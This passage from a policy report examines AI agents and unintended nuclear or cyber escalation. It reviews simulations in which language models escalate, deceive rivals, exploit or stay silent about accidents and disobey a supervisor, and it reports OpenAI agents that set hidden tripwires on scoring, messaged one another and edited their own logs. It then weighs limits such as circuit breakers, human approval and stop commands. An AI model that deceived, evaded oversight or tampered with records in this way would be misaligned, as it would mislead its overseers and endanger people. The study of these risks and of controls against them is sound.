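Like Kroenig and Massa, Acton thinks that a leader would probably choose something less drastic than nuclear use. But he fears that a rival would misread several of the alternatives they list, such as dispersing missiles and putting bombers on alert. Kroenig and Massa's argument is a good reason to doubt that a lost warning link would lead directly to a nuclear launch, but a much weaker reason to think that the crisis would end with those steps.

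Kroenig and Massa also accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly increase the risk of a nuclear accident. Acton warns that fear of hackers could encourage such measures even in peacetime. Electronic locks prevent unauthorised launches, but a state might remove them for fear that hackers could use them to block a genuine order. It might also give lower-ranking officers advance authority to launch, as some teams did in Schneider's wargame. Those officers could then mistake a broken telephone line for the start of a war.

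## Do AI models escalate when they play leaders in a simulated crisis?

AI models often escalate when they play national leaders, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. In a 2026 tournament between three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. A much larger test the same year, which also included GPT-5.2, asked models for advice in a range of crises, and they chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers.

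Most of these results concern deliberate escalation, because the model picks a threat or a strike from a list of clearly labelled actions. Unintended escalation depends more on whether models misread a rival's accident, whether they give the same answer when asked twice, and whether a deadline changes their behaviour. The simulations provide some evidence on all three.

### From eight invented nations to two superpowers

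Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues gave language models control of eight invented countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

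*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not make the models safer, and some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Under RAND's rule for disobedient subordinates, such a strike would count as accidental escalation.

Kenneth Payne ran a more elaborate simulation at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear forces and the other had the larger army. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329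 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then signalled which step it would take and chose an action, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The actions came from a 30-step version of Kahn's ladder that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. After both had acted, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

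The table shows how often each model reached the higher steps. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the agents "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold." The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

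The ladder also had eight steps below the status quo, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that the models may have treated any concession as if it would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a side that conceded would usually have lost territory, and territory decided who won.

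Newspapers focused on the finding that 95 per cent of games involved nuclear use, which is easy to misunderstand. A game lasts many turns, and one nuclear strike is enough to count it. According to a LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model took an action at that level in at most 11 per cent of its choices. The count also includes every step above the first nuclear strike, and two of those steps are only threats. In one game, Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

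### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne added accidents to imitate the fog of war. Whenever a model chose a step at or above nuclear signalling, the game could raise it by one to three steps. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Payne told the model that its action had changed by accident, but showed its rival only the result.

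Accidents occurred on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent). That frequency comes from the accident rule and is weak evidence about the models. If two sides each take ten nuclear-level actions, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent.

When a model escalated by accident, the prompts invited it to consider signalling this to its rival, but no model ever did. Some looked for an advantage instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to keep the territory it had gained.

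Rival models treated accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 attributed it to a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a real crisis, a government that made this mistake might retaliate for an accident.

The evidence for such a spiral is weaker than the quotations suggest. Payne illustrates the misreadings with excerpts, but he does not compare how rivals responded to accidents and to equally severe deliberate steps, so it is unclear how much extra escalation the accidents caused.

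The game's design also encouraged models to misread accidents as intentional. It showed each model a record of its rival's signals and actions, marked large gaps between them as major escalations, and kept the worst in a list of "significant past deceptions", which could include accidents. The models also often did deceive one another, so a rival that assumed a sudden jump was intentional would often have been right. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, but in the middle of the escalation ladder 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced.

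The models never tried to explain what had happened, even though their silence left the rival with only the hostile interpretation. The rival might not have believed an explanation, but Kennedy faced the same problem over the stray U-2 and still sent one.

Three games reached full nuclear war, two of them because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and, in the other, a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets. The rule turned both choices into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy first strike.

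The LessWrong post objects that accidents in the simulation could only make a model's actions more escalatory, never less. Real malfunctions can also stop an attack, for example when an order gets lost or a missile fails to launch. The post adds that both accidental wars ended the game immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. Payne's totals still count both wars against GPT-5.2. On this view, Claude's apparent refusal to escalate to the highest level may be partly due to luck.

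These are fair criticisms of the totals. But an accident can move a model at most three steps, so one could cause full nuclear war only because GPT-5.2 had already deliberately escalated to within three steps of it.

### Restraint until the deadline

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use far more often when it faced a deadline. Without one, it looked like the most cautious of the three models, reaching that level in only one of six appearances and losing all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, even in so few games.

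GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict this change. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won the game. The United States misjudged China in much the same way during the Korean War.

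It is less clear that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that only decisive nuclear action could save them. In another, they read that the government faced destruction and had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, but he gives no figures.

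Payne gave each step of the escalation ladder a score, hidden from the models, that ran up to 1,000 for full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect better with a simpler experiment. In each round, pairs of models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for each model were attacking a rival that did nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacked. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but only some of the models were told this.

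| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players who can exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Each figure comes from 80 games across four models. The first two versions differ only in whether the players were told when the game would end, so that information must account for the difference. Game theory predicts this result. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both should attack. Expecting that, each side has a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning works back to the start. The models' outputs included this argument explicitly, and the models attacked after fewer than two peaceful rounds on average, whereas GPT-5.2 held back until the last moment in Payne's games. The four models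 may have been applying a textbook argument rather than responding to pressure.

The drop to 42.5 per cent is encouraging because the chance to send reassuring messages prevented many wars, even though a player could promise peace and attack in the same round.

If deadlines do change how a model behaves, peacetime exercises could mislead both sides. A ministry might test an agent in exercises with no fixed end, find it restrained and give it more authority. A rival that had watched the agent for years would also expect restraint. If an ultimatum then set a deadline, the agent might escalate even though its orders had not changed, and the officials who had delegated the authority would have escalated inadvertently.

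### The same question asked five times

Payne's models played too few games to show how stable their choices were. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about the stakes, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

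In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state. It could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or the use of nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

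A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed on only 43 per cent of questions. This sounds worse than it is, because a model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that on 24 per cent of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

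Some of this variation arises because the researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. A ministry could choose a setting that makes the answers more repeatable, but repeatable answers can still be dangerous. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios and also the most willing to recommend nuclear use.

An agent whose answers vary between runs is hard to approve safely. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An official who tests it three times has about an even chance of never seeing that recommendation, and may grant the agent authority as a result. A rival has even less information for predicting what the agent will do.

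The choice of country had a larger effect than dramatic wording. Across all models, the share of nuclear answers was 10 per cent when they advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. Sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for only three models, and by about 8 percentage points at most. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear policies differ. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

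In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested whether newer models would destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese but in none when they were American. When it played the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs, and when the roles were reversed it never struck. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test is small, but it suggests that a government should not expect a rival's agent to behave like its own, even if both use the same model.

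### What the list leaves out, and what language adds

A fixed list of answers can force a model to choose one it would not otherwise give. To check this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added and asked for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Two of the experts compared the 40 alternatives with what each model usually chose. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert thought the alternative amounted to the same thing, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the other 12, eight were milder or more cooperative and four were more forceful.

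The original list therefore seems to have included most of what the models would recommend. But it had no option to consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more information. Those are among the best ways to discover that a crisis is based on a misunderstanding, so the test provides little evidence about whether models would check for one.

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game on behalf of a nuclear-armed country. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. When the country was winning comfortably and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of English runs but in no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese runs.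 When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, but when its country was losing badly, it launched at least 90 per cent of the time in both languages.

Touchent then gave Claude an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up moral consequences and the loss of life, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons draws heavily on the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training data to confirm this.

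One comparison within English is at least as troubling. Claude launched in 40 per cent of runs when it had no instruction about language and in 93 per cent when it was told to do all its analysis in English. A ministry could add such a line to an agent's orders for clerical reasons without suspecting that it would affect the agent's judgement. Each figure comes from 30 runs, enough to establish a difference of that size.

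Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language, even Japanese, and four of those five launched almost every time.

### How much of the escalation comes from the rules?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. They expected escalation, but the players avoided war and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. The players still avoided war after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

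League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain part of the difference. They also cannot say whether the lack of set goals or the freedom to invent moves explains why their first games were so much calmer than Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

GPT-5.2's record across three of the studies also suggests that the rules matter a great deal.

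| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country, with no game to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Plays up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Plays the same rival, but will lose if it is behind when time runs out | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Makes the last move against a defenceless rival, with orders to win | 93–100% of runs |

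The rows are not strictly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question offers only one. Still, nuclear use was most common where the rules rewarded it most. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and in Touchent's, a launch always won. Neither game scored the aftermath of a nuclear war, which a real leader would have to live with. The human players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, who had no live opponent to beat, rarely used nuclear weapons.

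This is a strong reason not to treat the results as forecasts, but a weaker reason to trust AI agents, because governments give their agents goals too. An agent ordered to stop an attack is more like the players in League and Dawson's third game than those in the first two. The wording of a goal can also matter. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

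*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes more of the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record could therefore overestimate how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons.

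A model that learned this lesson might also expect too much aggression from its rivals. Payne's results on this are mixed. Gemini tended to overestimate the aggression of its opponents' next moves and GPT-5.2 to underestimate it, while Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. League and Dawson noticed a different effect of training in Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. An agent that repeats history like this could miss what makes a new crisis different.

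Training and goals probably both contribute to escalation. League and Dawson's players had the same kind of training in all their games, so training alone can't explain why they escalated only in the last one. But the goal alone doesn't explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved differently under the same rules in Payne's open-ended games.

Others doubt that this matters much, because no government would let a language model decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states would first need to be sure an enemy could not manipulate the model with false data. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of these decisions. Even Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark and sells AI to the military, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not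 make these decisions.

That objection addresses launch authority but not advice. A leader who asks for options and receives three, one of them a nuclear threat, may take the threat more seriously than if nobody had suggested it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that simulations can become a source of bad advice if planners rely on them. The danger is greatest when a language model also referees, because models then determine both what each side attempts and whether it succeeds. Matlin would use such games to look for an agent's failures but would not accept good performance as proof that it is safe.

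The models in these studies are also out of date. Newer versions have quickly replaced Payne's three, as he expected. Fitoussi's test suggests the newer models still have odd and uneven preferences, but it is far too small to show whether they escalate less.

An even larger gap is that the simulations show the models which steps are escalatory. A model that selects "nuclear threat" from a list can see that it is escalating. The agent that disabled the telephone company's server had no such label, and neither did the American planners who wanted to hunt Soviet submarines in the Barents Sea. A closer test of inadvertent escalation would give an agent a routine defensive task on a realistic network where one ordinary-looking machine also carried a rival's missile warnings. Researchers could then measure how often the agent disabled that machine and how often it stopped to ask.

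## What limits can a state build into its own agents?

A state can limit where its agents act, how often they respond and how long their authority lasts, and it doesn't need a rival's consent to do so. Many proposals borrow the idea of a circuit breaker, a preset rule or mechanism that halts or slows automated action when it reaches a limit. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, so there is evidence of how well they work and how hard it is to choose the right limit.

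### How stock exchanges halt a panic

American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones share index fell by 22.6 per cent in a day. The current rules are based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If it falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day.

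The exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, says that in October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 per cent halted the market. A second halt an hour later closed it for the day, and the prospect of closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10 per cent. This proved too high in the flash crash of 2010, when prices fell about 9 per cent without triggering a halt.

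The current 7 per cent trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time and that price swings soon subsided. Its members had an interest in finding that the halts worked, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although prices swung more just after it reopened. The halts gave traders time to think but did not change the bad news, and prices fell further after all four.

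A circuit breaker can also cause the panic it is meant to stop if traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found support for this "magnet effect" in a mathematical model and in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that halts on two days in January 2016 failed to calm Chinese markets. But the American working group saw no sign of the effect in 2020, and WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts.

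### What two hostile states lack

A stock exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, so nobody loses by stopping first. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* identifies this central control as the essence of a circuit breaker, and two hostile states lack it. They also have no index that both trust to trigger a halt. Neither state can cancel the other's mistakes, whereas in March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had been executed after the halts began.

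Even friendly institutions find it hard to stop at the same time. The exchanges rehearse their trading halts four times a year, and in March 2020 their staff were on an open conference call before each halt began. The futures exchange in Chicago still stopped about a minute late, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

*Preventing a flash war* proposes an "escalation metric" that would combine the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the metric rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause their attacks while surveillance continued. This would require a treaty, so a state acting alone needs limits that work even if its rival has none. The metric would also miss an attack on the telephone company's server that carried a rival's missile warnings, because disabling one machine would barely change the total.

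### Where an agent may act

The strictest limit confines an agent to its owner's networks and blocks any attempt to reach a machine elsewhere. This removes most of the danger that a rival will mistake defence for attack, and it ends an automated exchange after the first round.

A government could write this limit into the agent's orders, but it is safer to withhold the passwords and connections the agent would need to leave. In Anthropic's tests, the effect of a written reminder faded within a few steps. Technical barriers can also fail, as the open connection in those tests showed, so a careful government would use both.

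An agent confined to its own state's networks cannot disrupt an attack at its source. The boundary can also be unclear when armed forces rent computers in commercial clouds. And the agent can still do serious harm at home. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems. If one of those systems carried the state's missile warnings, the disruption would deprive its leaders of information when they needed it most.

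A government can give agents that act abroad a list of forbidden targets, such as hospitals and missile-warning networks. The list addresses the danger of entanglement, but it does not protect a machine that nobody knew belonged on it. A list of permitted targets protects such machines better, because the agent must leave alone any machine it cannot identify.

If either list is too secret to give to the agent, the ministry could keep it on its own systems and make the agent ask permission before each action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage civilian computer systems, similarly uses a gateway to hold risky actions until a person approves them. But an agent on an air-gapped network couldn't contact the ministry to ask.

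### How often an agent may respond

A cap stops an agent after a set number of responses, or forbids responses above a set strength. It would limit the runaway exchange between two automated defences, in which each reply was 1.2 times as strong as the last. After 15 replies, that exchange was about 15 times as intense as when it started. If a cap had stopped it after three replies, it would have reached only about 1.7 times its starting intensity (1.2³).

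A state acting alone can stop only its own agent. Suppose the state that suffers the first attack limits its agent to three replies, while its rival's system has no limit and answers every reply. The exchange then ends after six replies, at about three times its starting intensity.

| Limit | Highest intensity within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| One side only matches each attack, while the other adds a fifth | 3.6 |
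| One side stops after three replies of its own | 3.0 |
| The exchange stops after three replies in total | 1.7 |

If only one state caps its agent's replies, the cap helps a great deal when the rival's system only retaliates. But a rival trying to win would keep attacking, and officials would have to decide what to do next. A cap also doesn't stop the agent's first reply from disabling something vital. A cap on the strength of replies has another weakness, which is that the agent has to guess how much damage it has done abroad.

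The cap also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, since 500 copies with three responses each could make 1,500. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole groups of agents. One possible trigger is a sudden surge in interactions between them. The breakers would slow the busiest agents after a small breach and pause all non-essential activity after a serious one.

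*Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds a breaker that hands a problem to a person if an agent has repeatedly failed to fix it or if the agent's latest change has not helped. This would suit cyber defence, where an agent that has failed three times to stop an intrusion may try something more drastic the fourth time.

### When an agent must wait or stop

*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes another design, in which an agent must get a person's approval for any irreversible action, even one that seems to follow every rule. The agent must also ask when it cannot tell whether an action is allowed. This design addresses the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models.

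In a crisis, though, it is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. An agent can restart a paused server in seconds, but by then the rival may have dispersed its missiles. A government worried about escalation would have to require approval for any disruption abroad, however brief.

A state can also make an agent's authority expire unless someone renews it. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, each approval covers one exact action and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. A ministry could apply this more broadly by having permission to act abroad expire after 12 hours. This would limit how long an agent could keep following orders after the policy behind them had changed, and it would work on an air-gapped network because the software needs only a clock to enforce it.

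Expiry might also have a magnet effect, in which an agent hurries to act before its authority lapses. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in Payne's simulated crises when it faced a deadline. Extending that result to expiry is speculation, but a ministry could test it before relying on the limit.

A pause on lost contact stops an agent from starting new actions abroad when it has received no message from its owner for a set time. This keeps the agent from attacking after a ceasefire it doesn't know about. Many drones already circle or fly home when they lose their control link.

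The Soviet Union planned for lost contact in the opposite way. Its Dead Hand system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. Once switched on in a crisis, it would look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and could not reach the leadership, it would give a junior official in a bunker the authority to launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that Moscow deployed the system, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that some former officials said it never entered service. A government that expects to lose its networks early in a war might give its cyber agents more freedom so that they could still retaliate, as some players in Schneider's wargame did with nuclear launch.

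### Stopping an agent and proving what it did

With a stop command, an authorised official can halt every copy of an agent at once. This is the only of these limits that can deal with a danger nobody foresaw. It also supports an apology, because the rival can see the intrusion end. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and that took about three days in the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

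Stopping agents one at a time may not be enough. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes how some of the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach set hidden tripwires to learn about the scoring system and pass the results to other agents, even though they noted in their reasoning that doing so could end their own runs.

Continuous logs are meant to help investigators and persuade a suspicious rival after an incident, but they do not stop an agent from acting. The agent must not be able to edit them, since OpenAI's agents altered some of theirs. A government could also give a neutral state a digital fingerprint of each day's log. If the government later released the log, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the log had not been changed since that day, though not that it was accurate to begin with.

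Logs also help little until somebody understands them. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' unauthorised messages weeks before they understood what the signs meant.

### Which limits are in force?

Human approval is the only one of these limits known to be in wide use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most commercial agents include points where a person can inspect, correct or reject an action. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) finds that all the defensive AI systems governments have publicly disclosed raise alerts and leave each action to an analyst.

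The same paper describes a hypothetical system that is more autonomous but has strong limits. It could not disrupt anything outside the state's own networks, it would have a kill switch, and legislators would review its logs within 30 days. In the paper's own scoring, human control over the system was adequate for most uses, but not for use against purely civilian targets. Three independent raters all judged the control inadequate. It is therefore unclear whether a government that adopted most of the available limits would have enough.

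| Limit | Closest example in use | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Own networks only | US Army agents on the Pentagon's network | An explicit ban kept one Claude model out of a real company's system in replays |
| Forbidden targets | Military rules that protect civilians | No known test with agents in a crisis |
| Cap on responses | Stock market halts | Calmer trading in America in 2020, but not in China in 2016 |
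| Human approval | Most commercial agents | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Authority that lapses | None known for state agents | No known test in a crisis |
| Pause on lost contact | Drones | No known test with cyber agents |
| Stop command | British government tests | Worked within an hour once staff noticed |
| Logs | AI developers' own records | Explained the 2026 intrusions, sometimes months later |

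Few laws or military rules require such limits for cyber agents. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber systems. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, observe that existing rules assume people are at the centre of decisions. Dotterrer and colleagues say no organisation has yet specifically addressed the new problems autonomous agents pose.

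The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. According to another Just Security article, a government memo on private companies' cyber operations does not exclude AI agents. Limits written only for soldiers might therefore not cover contractors. Breaking Defense reported that, after a wargame with industry, the head of Army Cyber Command said "we've got to determine risk acceptance" for agents.

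### Could an enemy exploit the limits?

An enemy that knew about a cap of three responses could use decoys to provoke all three, then begin its real attack. *Preventing a flash war* acknowledges that a circuit breaker could favour an aggressor who stays just below the trigger. It accepts the risk of short-term defeats for defenders in exchange for keeping a skirmish from becoming a wider war.

A government can reduce this danger by having the breaker pause only its agents' actions abroad. The agents could still block traffic and isolate infected machines at home. An enemy that tripped the breaker would escape only automatic retaliation, because officials could still order their own. The government could also keep secret the exact number that trips the breaker, though a secret limit does less to reassure a rival.

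This answer works less well in a war, when a state may need its agents to keep disrupting enemy networks. A pause on lost contact is especially vulnerable because the enemy can trigger it by cutting the link. The enemy would gain less from doing so if the agent instead finished the task its owner had already approved and started nothing new.

Human approval has a different weakness. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that checking every action removes the benefit of speed, while checking too seldom lets errors build up. Approval can also become a formality, as it did for the software testers who missed most of the dangerous commands. Asking people to judge an agent's whole plan instead of each step would probably help, but nobody has shown that ministers would read plans carefully during an attack.

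A rival that puts no such limits on its agents might also gain an advantage. This worry is strongest for attacks, because an agent that waits for approval will sometimes miss its chance. It is much weaker for defence, since banning a state's agents from disrupting foreign machines does not stop them from quickly repairing its own. *Preventing a flash war* argues that limits could speed up adoption, because commanders will use only systems they trust not to start a disaster. The article offers no military evidence for this, and governments have adopted risky weapons before.

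### Threats that nobody can call off

A government may also decide against a stop command. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The threat may be more convincing if a computer will launch the weapons automatically, since no leader can then back down at the last moment.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike on Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Vladimir Putin had ordered the military to respond, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

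| Participants | Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

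In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, and 10.9 per cent strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. The wording of the automated threat stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the later experiments, which may explain why the effect on support was weaker in the second experiment.

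The politicians' answers are harder to explain because automation made them less willing to attack but did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. The two groups' results are not directly comparable, because each politician read both versions and each member of the public read only one.

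The experiments probably show the threat at its strongest, because a real government would have to wonder whether the system existed and whether someone could still switch it off. Even under these conditions, between 42 and 47 per cent of people in the first experiment supported defying Putin. The results also concern nuclear weapons, and an automatic cyber response would be much less frightening.

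Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and their first experiment shows one of its drawbacks. Participants thought an accidental launch was more than 13 percentage points more likely with automation. That fear might help a government that wants to frighten its rival into backing down, but an accident would hurt both sides.

Automatic retaliation also cannot deter a rival that does not realise it is about to cross a threshold. If Russia had secretly ordered automatic retaliation for any loss of warning data, the agent that disabled the telephone company's server would have triggered it, even though the agent's owner had never received a threat.

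## What could rival states agree on to stop an unintended crisis?

Rival states could agree to use a direct line to explain their agents' unexpected actions, to keep agents out of one another's nuclear networks, and to report certain accidents. Such agreements, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, lower the risk of misunderstanding without requiring either side to give up a weapon. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but as far as is publicly known, it was not yet working by late November.

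### Hotlines, answered and unanswered

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. The Soviet ambassador gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle, and the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language, so a hasty interpreter could not distort a leader's words. Operators tested the line every hour, so they would have noticed quickly if it broke.

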